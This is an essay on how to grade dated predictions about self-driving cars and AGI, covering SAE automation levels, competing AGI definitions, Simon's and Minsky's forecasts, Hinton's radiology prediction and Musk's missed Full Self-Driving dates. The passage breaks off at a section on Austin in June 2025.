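# Dated predictions about self-driving cars and AGI, and what happened when the dates passed

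## What counts as a dated claim, and how one can be graded

A dated capability claim is a public statement that a technology will be able to do a specific thing by a specific time. Executives and researchers have made many such claims about self-driving cars and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at most intellectual work. Investors and governments plan around these dates, so it matters how often the claims come true. In 2016, for example, Ford announced a driverless car for commercial service in 2021. That year passed without one, and in October 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", as Naughton and Raymunt (2022) reported in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*.

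This case is among the easiest to grade, but the grade still depends on which of Ford's sentences is being graded.

### The parts of a claim

A claim has a speaker, a capability, a scope, a date and a stated confidence. Changing any one of them can change the grade.

The speaker matters because some speakers control the outcome. A car maker that names a year for its own product is making a promise as well as a forecast, while a professor who names a year for the whole field is only forecasting.

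Capability and scope are easy to confuse. Ford's press release of 16 August 2016, which Electrek reprinted in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), described a car without a steering wheel or pedals (the capability), in high volume, for ride-hailing or ride-sharing (the scope). On its website Ford added that the car would operate "within geo-fenced areas", meaning inside mapped boundaries that limit where a driverless service may run. If Ford had opened a service with ten such cars in one suburb in December 2021, it would have delivered the capability on time, but the "high-volume" part of the claim would still have been false.

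Predictions often give relative dates, such as "next year", "within five years" or "during this president's term". A grader first has to turn these into calendar dates, and this goes wrong more often than one might think. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects and grades AI predictions every year. Readers of her 2025 list found that she had attached the year 2035 to a passage about the decade *after* transformative AI arrives, whenever that may be, and she replaced it. Another forecaster pointed out that his prediction had not expired yet.

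Stated confidence is the part that later retellings lose most easily. Four common wordings commit the speaker to quite different things:

- "We will" asserts the outcome outright. If the outcome fails to appear, the speaker was wrong.
- "We expect" offers a forecast. The speaker thinks the outcome more likely than not, by some unstated margin, and a single miss counts against the speaker's judgement only mildly.
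- "We may" rules nothing out, so no outcome can prove it false. A listener can still come away remembering the date and forgetting the "may".
- "Our goal is" reports what the speaker is trying to do. It is true as long as the effort is real, and a miss shows that the effort fell short.

Ford used wordings of different strength for the same car. In its press release, it announced "its intent to have" the vehicle in 2021. On its website it wrote "we will have", and a few paragraphs later called this an "ambitious goal". The magazine Government Technology ran the news under a headline that began "We Will", the same verb Ford had used on its website. By October 2022 Ford was using a weaker verb. According to Just Auto, it recalled that when it invested in the start-up Argo AI in 2017, it had "anticipated" bringing the technology broadly to market by 2021. The fairest practice is probably to grade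 the strongest wording the speaker published and record the weaker wordings next to it.

Stating a probability removes much of this trouble. In the same collection by jessicata, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and defines AGI. Two other forecasts give no probability. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, also in the collection, calls the automation of any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028 "near guaranteed", and OpenAI is "pretty confident" of systems that make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, though it adds that it could be wrong.

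### Supervised cars and driverless cars

There is at least a common vocabulary for self-driving cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ in how they divide the work of driving between the human and the system.

| Level | What the system does while switched on | What the human does |
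|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set limits | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
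| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

The most important distinction for dated claims is between Level 2 and Level 4. Even if a Level 2 car steers itself across a city for an hour without a mistake, the person behind the wheel is still the driver. SAE tells that person, "You must constantly supervise these support features", in its public chart, reprinted in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). A Level 4 car needs nobody to do this. Unsupervised driving means driving with no human in or near the car who is responsible for taking over, and a robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver.

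A speaker can mislead, carelessly or deliberately, by giving a level number without the system's operating limits, because the number alone is a poor guide to difficulty. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is harder to engineer. So "Level 4 by 2021" could describe a shuttle on a closed course or a taxi in central Chicago. SAE also warns against calling a slow Level 4 car inside a geofenced city centre "fully automated", since only Level 5 fits that description.

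Another gap is that, according to SAE, no test or set of tests can conclusively verify a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver is ready to intervene, so a company can correctly say it has Level 4 cars on the road before it has carried one passenger without a safety driver. It is better to check whether the driver's seat is empty than to check the level. SAE also advises against the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous", which appear in most of the famous claims, because people use them for anything from partial assistance to a car with no driver.

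Whether a car that gets remote help counts as Level 4 is harder to settle. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that the American robotaxi services all rely on people in control rooms whom a car can call when it is stuck, and he argues that this falls short of what Level 4 promises. His reading is stricter than that of SAE, which lists a "remote assistant" among the human roles at Level 4 and withholds the level only where the system depends on a remote person to take over when it fails. But Brooks has a point about what the public expected. He recalls that in 2017 a self-driving car meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere, whereas it now means a taxi service in certain cities.

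### Why AGI has no agreed test

AGI lacks even a shared scale. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could do almost any job in an organisation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, recounts this history and states that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI.

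"Human-level intelligence" does not work as a test for AGI because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains, there is no standard human to compare with, no agreed list of tasks, and no agreed way of adding up a person's abilities. Researchers and companies have instead proposed definitions that measure different things.

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 has an economic definition, which the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, compares with those of its rivals: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
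- In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), thirty-three researchers chose the abilities of a well-educated adult, split them into ten domains taken from psychological testing, and scored the OpenAI models GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.
- The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns a skill it has never met, whatever it can already do.
- Burnell and colleagues propose ten mental faculties and a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median person on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten, and the two could plausibly arrive years apart.

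Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how much the choice of definition matters. He assessed one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, under six families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be judged under the economic definition without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced, and the last position rejects yes-or-no answers altogether. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact tally should not carry much weight, but it is hard to dispute that the definitions lead to different results.

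In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Test scores also depended on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisers cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*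 (2026). Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years earlier.

A grader can only judge a prediction by its resolution criteria, the test the speaker gave in advance for deciding whether it came true. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. jessicata marked that prediction false. "AGI by 2028" with no definition cannot be graded, and a grader can only record what the speaker later decides it meant.

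### What can happen when the date comes

Eight outcomes cover nearly all the cases.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Met on time | The thing existed, as originally worded, by the date |
| Met late | The thing existed, as originally worded, after the date |
| Date moved | The speaker gave a new date for the same thing |
| Scope narrowed | The speaker counted the claim as met for a smaller place, group or task than the original words covered |
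| Term redefined | The speaker kept the word and changed what it meant |
| Recast as an aspiration | The speaker later described the prediction as a goal or a hope |
| Dropped in silence | The date passed and the speaker did not return to it |
| Openly conceded | The speaker said that the thing had not happened or would not |

The first two grades describe the world and the other six describe the speaker's conduct, so one claim can receive several. For example, a company might move a date twice, then open a small service and call the promise kept. "Dropped in silence" is always provisional, since an interview that nobody has found may contain an admission.

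The main safeguard in grading a prediction is to leave its original wording alone. Brooks has not changed the text of his predictions since he published them on 1 January 2018; he adds only dated comments. He also keeps a category called "hemming and hawing", for deliveries that look like the promised thing while undisclosed people do part of the work. The category is useful but open to interpretation. Brooks had predicted that no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off would run in a major American city before 2032. By his own account, the robotaxi company Waymo had a service in San Francisco by the start of 2025 that "looks and feels like this", but he declines to count it fully because of the remote helpers. His strict reading counts against the car companies and also favors his own forecast. That does not make it wrong, but setting the test before the event would have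 avoided the argument.

### The slippage ratio

For lateness a single number helps. The slippage ratio is the time a thing actually took divided by the time promised, both counted from the day of the claim:

slippage ratio = (date of delivery − date of claim) ÷ (date promised − date of claim)

Suppose a company says in January 2020 that its drones will deliver parcels in a certain city within two years, and the service opens in January 2026. The company promised two years and took six, so the ratio of actual to promised time is 3. A ratio of 1 means the service opened on time, and a ratio below 1 means it opened early.

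If the drones have still not flown by January 2026, the ratio is "at least 3" and keeps rising. Each restated promise needs its own ratio. Had the company said in January 2022 that the service was now one year away, that second claim would score 4, worse than the first, although the company was by then closer to delivering. The ratio measures how far to stretch a speaker's dates but not how much harm the delay did, so it treats a three-month promise that took nine months the same as a two-year promise that took six years.

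### The limits of any collection

No collection of old predictions is a fair sample, because people retell spectacular misses for years but barely notice when a company meets a date. Brooks's scorecard reproduces a 2017 snapshot of twenty predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as met. The same scorecard mentions only in passing that Waymo added Austin and Atlanta during 2025, the two cities it had promised.

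jessicata is frank about the problem. The predictions about 2025 in her collection mostly overestimated AI, but she calls it a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking things. The collection contains errors in the other direction too, one of them her own: she had guessed that a certain word puzzle, or something close to it, would still defeat language models, and they solved it.

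A list of failed predictions doesn't show the base rate, which is how often claims of the same kind have come true. A list of twenty failures would look the same whether they came from twenty-five claims, which would be a damning record, or from two hundred, which would be a decent one.

Forecasts that give a probability need to be graded differently. Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the event is graded "false". But that is weak evidence about McLau's judgment, since even a forecaster with perfect judgment should expect about four in ten forecasts made at 60% to fail. A median date, the year by which a forecaster thinks the chance reaches one half, needs the same treatment. A forecaster who gives 2028 as a median thinks the event is as likely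 as not to come later. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether the stated odds were any good, and most of the executives who named a year gave no odds.

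## Researchers' predictions from Herbert Simon to Geoffrey Hinton

Researchers were predicting dates for AI decades before car makers predicted them for driverless cars. Like the car makers, most of them gave no odds. Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and Geoffrey Hinton come up in nearly every argument about such dates. They knew the technology as well as anyone alive and weren't announcing products, so their dates should have been good if technical knowledge were enough.

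### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and the two published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints its four predictions with much of the argument around them. Within ten years, Simon said,

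- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

The two men were extrapolating from their own work. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb to search for proofs. It found them for 38 of 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. People had already proved all of these theorems. Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but he gave the dates without a similar caution.

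The chess prediction came true after almost forty years. In 1967, when the ten years ran out, MIT's program Mac Hack was entering amateur tournaments and losing most of its games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997, which gives a slippage ratio of about 4. Kasparov kept his title because the match was an exhibition, but it would be pedantic to count this against Simon and Newell, since their speech made an exception for rules that keep computers out. At least one chess player doubted the prediction early. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes him recalling that he had read the articles on the program behind it and laughed "because I knew too much about chess".

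It is harder to say when Simon's prediction about a theorem came true, because he did not specify what makes a theorem important or how much of the discovery the computer must do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, but they devised the argument themselves and used a computer to check the cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune found a proof of the Robbins conjecture by itself, settling a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A lenient grader could count this as fulfilling the prediction, which gives a ratio of 3.9. However, the result mattered mostly to specialists, and a person had supplied the statement to be proved.

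The results of 2026 were clearly important. AI produced proofs of several famous open problems that year, and in November mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics that had been solved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The result that best fits "discover and prove" is probably one on matrix multiplication that OpenAI released on 24 November. Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes a number of steps that grows as a power of n. Over decades, researchers had lowered the best known power from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true answer to be 2. OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication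 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The system thus did more than prove or disprove a statement that people had given it. The result came 69 years after a prediction that allowed ten, a ratio of 6.9.

Nobody can say when the prediction about music came true, because Simon named no critics whose verdict would count. He reported only that a "competent judge" already found the ILLIAC computer's compositions interesting. Many psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, and some wrote their theories as programs, but most did not write theirs that way, in 1967 or later.

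Simon made a far broader claim in 1965. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. "Any work" includes plumbing and nursing as well as mathematics. Machines were nowhere near capable of all that in 1985 and still aren't in 2026, so the ratio of elapsed to predicted time is at least 3 and still rising. Later retellings tend to leave out that Simon was predicting what machines could do, not how employers would use them. As an economist, he expected people to stay in work because the choice between a person and a machine depends on their relative costs.

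### Minsky's generation

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, was just as confident but less precise. In his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He set no test for "substantially solved", and a generation has no fixed length. If it means 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers could beat strong chess players but could not hold a conversation or reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

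A better-known prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in November 1970, in a *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a few months later it would be a genius. Minsky afterwards said that Darrach had misquoted him.

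Some evidence supports Darrach. He reported that he had checked the timetable with other researchers, and that many of them thought it wishful and asked for fifteen years instead. This suggests that he had some such number when he spoke to them, but not that he had recorded it correctly. It is fairest to mark the 1970 quotation as disputed and to judge Minsky on the book, whose wording is certainly his. The book's prediction also failed, so this does little to improve his record.

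### What Hinton said in 2016

Hinton's prediction is the most recent of the three and the easiest to check. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has since won the Nobel Prize in physics, spoke at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. He told radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, that they were like "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He said people should stop training radiologists now because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten years, and both periods have now passed.

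The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling and remembers no pushback from Rich Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers who were on stage. Looking back, he separates Hinton's forecast that AI would read images better than radiologists from Hinton's advice that hospitals should stop training them. The advice follows from the forecast only if radiologists do little except read images, and if cheaper reading does not lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton was an authority on image recognition but had no special knowledge of hospitals.

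### Whether AI reads scans better than radiologists

The forecast about reading images had not come true after five years. Some programs did well at particular tasks, but Gans writes that even in 2025 most of them looked for a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

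The evidence at ten years is much better for Hinton. On 18 September 2026 the journal *Science* published DAMO RADAR, a model from Alibaba's research institute and a hospital at Zhejiang University that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The model learned by matching CT scans with doctors' reports on them, so doctors did not have to outline every lesion by hand. The researchers then gave the scans of 300 patients to the model and to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. On average the model did better than 23 of the 26, and the three who beat it were all senior and did so narrowly. The comparison covers only the abdomen, and it probably favors the model somewhat, because in ordinary practice a radiologist would also know the patient's complaint, history and laboratory results.

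A large Swedish trial gives stronger evidence on breast screening, but on a different question. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening ...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though a difference of that size could be chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work.

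The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It shows that a screening programme can find more cancers with far fewer human readings, which is a large change, though less than Hinton predicted. The AI never read alone, so the trial cannot show that deep learning does better than radiologists.

For reading images, the fairest grade is false at five years and partly met at ten, for a narrower scope than the original prediction covered. A LessWrong post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, had proposed a harder test, that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, leaving aside any legal requirement for a physician. AI has not passed that test. One objection to the post was that much of radiology is image-guided surgery, which has little to do with reading images.

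### What happened to radiologists' jobs

The advice to stop training radiologists turned out much worse than the forecast. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is a shortage. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey by the medical site Medscape. (Gans gives $520,000 for 2025, which is close to the survey's implied figure for 2024.) In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

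The widely read figure in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a shortfall of 600 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, refers to the technologists who operate the scanners, not to radiologists.

Several things kept radiologists busy. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging faster and cheaper. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. They spend the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching, and some carry out procedures.

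Others had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, and Gans writes that since the canary is alive, people should be more confident that AI will not displace humans. That goes further than the evidence, because radiologists have prospered while AI did part of the reading, under payment rules that require a human to do the last part. Nobody has yet seen what happens to the number of radiologists when a machine can read every kind of scan unaided and an insurer will pay for it. Herpfer claims, more carefully, that a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks.

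Advice of this kind can also do harm that a late forecast does not. A radiology residency in the United States lasts five or six years. If hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped around 2022, during that rise in caseloads, and reopened programmes would have taken another five or six years to produce more.

### What Hinton has conceded

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports these remarks. He admitted a mistake but also narrowed his original claim somewhat, because a call to stop training radiologists is hard to read as a remark about image analysis alone.

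A year later, in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton more bluntly called it "a bad prediction". The opinion piece *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his two reasons at length. The first was that demand for health care is elastic, so when reading a scan becomes cheaper, patients get more scans and hospitals do not need fewer radiologists. The second was that he had misunderstood the job. A former student of his, who "didn't particularly like people", had become a radiologist and did nothing but interpret scans, and Hinton had assumed he was typical. The chess player who laughed at Simon had similarly complained that the people making the prediction knew the program better than the activity it was supposed to master.

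Hinton now quotes himself as having said "about 5 years", which makes his prediction sound worse than it was, because he allowed for ten at the time. Few of the speakers who missed a date have explained in such detail why they were wrong. He still makes dated predictions. In December 2025 he predicted that during 2026 AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" (Ma, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). That prediction will be difficult to grade because he did not say how many jobs he meant.

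### Ninety-five old predictions

Three famous men are a poor sample of their field. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from literature published since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year the speaker had given a 50% chance. He and Kaj Sotala then looked at how many years ahead each prediction was.

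Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had passed showed much the same pattern. The usual explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant and far enough away that nobody will check within the researcher's career. Simon's prediction of twenty years falls inside this range, and Minsky's prediction of a generation falls near its far end. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

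"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, gave reasons to expect poor dates. People become good at judgments when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out. The paper also distinguished work that yields to steady effort, which project managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Its example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and it suggested that the problem's age was a hint that a proof was probably not close. The proof came fourteen years later, which is consistent with the paper's point that nobody could tell when it would come.

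The most quoted finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and many readers took this to mean that experts do no better than amateurs. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the finding rested on a spreadsheet error. The data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. One of its values, "expert authority", covered experts who gave no reasons, but also non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each counted in both groups, and the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach was listed under "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

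The study could not have supported the popular version even if the column had been correct. It compared how far ahead people placed human-level AI. Most of those dates had not arrived, so there was almost no data for measuring accuracy.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecasters' actual occupations, and Grace published his figures:

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
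|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the habit of putting human-level AI about two decades away looks strongest among futurists and people trying to build it. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, found a similar split in the 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates and doubtful entries. Among those made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The AGI researchers may know something that the others do not. Or the people who choose to work on AGI may be those who were already the most hopeful about it, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out.

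Selection similarly affects which predictions get into print. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although the gap varied a lot and one survey gave slightly earlier dates. The same thing seems to have happened in Simon and Minsky's time. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned data expected human-level AI in less than thirty years, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey shows no such optimism. Most of the computer scientists who answered it in the 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

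## Elon Musk's dates for self-driving Teslas, 2014 to 2026

Unlike the researchers, Elon Musk has some control over whether his predictions come true. He runs Tesla, so he chooses the cars' hardware and decides when to release the software. His dates are also much closer than the researchers' twenty years. From 2018 onwards he mostly said that self-driving was about a year away, and he kept saying so even though anyone could check his predictions at the end of each year.

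Most of Musk's predictions concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that Tesla has sold as an option since late 2016. Despite the name, the version in customers' cars was still a Level 2 system in December 2026, so the driver had to watch the road.

### The early dates

In October 2014 Musk said that a Tesla would "probably be 90-percent capable of autopilot" the next year. Tesla released Autopilot, its driver-assistance system for highways, in October 2015, so he was at least partly right. He also predicted in October 2014 that by 2023 people would be able to get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. They still can't do this in their own Teslas, which gives a slippage ratio of at least 1.3. The ratio is higher for every later date he gave for a car that takes its owner anywhere.

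Musk soon became much more optimistic. In October 2015 he said full autonomy was about three years away. Two months later he said a car that could drive on any road in any conditions was two years away (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). By June 2016 he was calling autonomous driving "a basically solved problem".

In a TED talk in spring 2017, Musk said people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, but he also gave a good explanation of why self-driving wasn't solved. He said the hard part was getting the system to work more than 99.9% of the time, because nobody would sleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. Someone who took two trips a day in such a car would crash about every sixteen months. The car would still look finished in almost any demonstration, and the remaining work would be to handle rare situations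 that engineers may not have seen yet.

The table follows the main promises up to 2024.

| Date | Musk's claim | Due | What existed by then | What he said next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | "full autonomy in about three years, maybe a bit sooner" | Late 2018 | Driver assistance under human supervision | Nov 2018: full self-driving "next year" |
| Dec 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Dec 2017 | Driver assistance under human supervision | Mar 2018: "all modes of driving by the end of next year" |
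| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch, including the charger" | End of 2017 | No such drive | Feb 2018: "three months, six months at the outside" |
| Feb 2019 | FSD "feature complete", with no interventions from parking lot to destination | End of 2019 | Driver assistance under human supervision | Apr 2020: robotaxi functions "still looking good for this year" |
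| Apr 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | No robotaxis; a test version of FSD for a small group of drivers | Jan 2021: "highly confident" of better-than-human reliability that year |
| Jan 2021 | The car will drive itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | The test version, for selected drivers who had to supervise it | Apr 2022: human-level ability "this year" |
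| Aug 2022 | Self-driving "in wide release at least in the U.S." | End of 2022 | The test version, open from November to every North American buyer of FSD, still under supervision | May 2023: full autonomy "gonna happen this year" |
| Jul 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | FSD under human supervision | Jan 2024: other car makers would see that it was real, "probably this year" |
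| Oct 2024 | "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | End of 2025 | Paid rides in both states, with a person in each car to step in | Jan 2026: a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026 |

Musk sounded more certain about a coast-to-coast drive as its date slipped. In October 2016 he called it a goal he felt "pretty good" about. In April 2017 he said that Tesla "should be able to" do it that November or December. On an earnings call in February 2018, after the deadline had passed, he said it would take six months at most. He had made a bolder prediction in January 2016, that within two years an owner would be able to summon a car from across the country and it would charge itself on the way. Nobody can do that yet. A reader's comment on CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* notes that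 a coast-to-coast drive does seem to have taken place about nine years after Musk announced the goal, with people doing the charging. That is between 7 and 8 times as long as he predicted, for a narrower feat than the one he described.

Musk's stated confidence was no guide to what would happen. In February 2019 he was certain that FSD would be feature complete that year and added, "That is not a question mark." In July 2023 he called himself the "boy who cried FSD" and conceded that he might be wrong again. The certain forecast and the apologetic one both failed. The joke at least admitted the earlier misses, but he made it while giving another year-end date. (In the fable the wolf does come in the end, so the nickname isn't purely a confession.)

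### The million robotaxis

Musk made his best-known prediction on 22 April 2019, at Tesla's Autonomy Day for investors. Tesla's engineers presented a new driving computer there. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports that the company rated its processing power at about seven times that of its nearest competitor's. Musk then said that cars with this computer would need no human oversight by the second quarter of 2020. They would work at Level 5, without a geofence. Owners would send them out as taxis when they weren't using them, and he thought a car could earn its owner up to $30,000 a year.

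Tesla had no robotaxis when Musk predicted a million within twenty months, but he was counting ordinary Teslas that owners had bought or soon would buy. A software update was supposed to convert them all at once, so the prediction was close to all-or-nothing. The number might have been roughly right if the software had been good enough, but it wasn't, and Tesla still had no robotaxis at the end of 2020.

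According to *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla 'robotaxis' in 2020*, Musk expected the taxis only in some places, because Tesla would not have regulatory approval everywhere. In April 2020 he called approval "the big unknown". But regulators don't explain the missed date. Throughout 2020 Tesla's software needed a human to watch it and take over, so Tesla had no driverless car for a regulator to approve or refuse.

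Tesla first carried passengers without a supervisor in the car in January 2026, so the ratio for having any robotaxis is 4. The ratio for having a million is at least 4.5. On 4 December 2026, the Texas register listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, about 0.2% of the promised fleet. Musk had expected to reach a million through owners' cars earning money on the side, but none of the listed robotaxis is an owner's car.

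### Austin in June 2025

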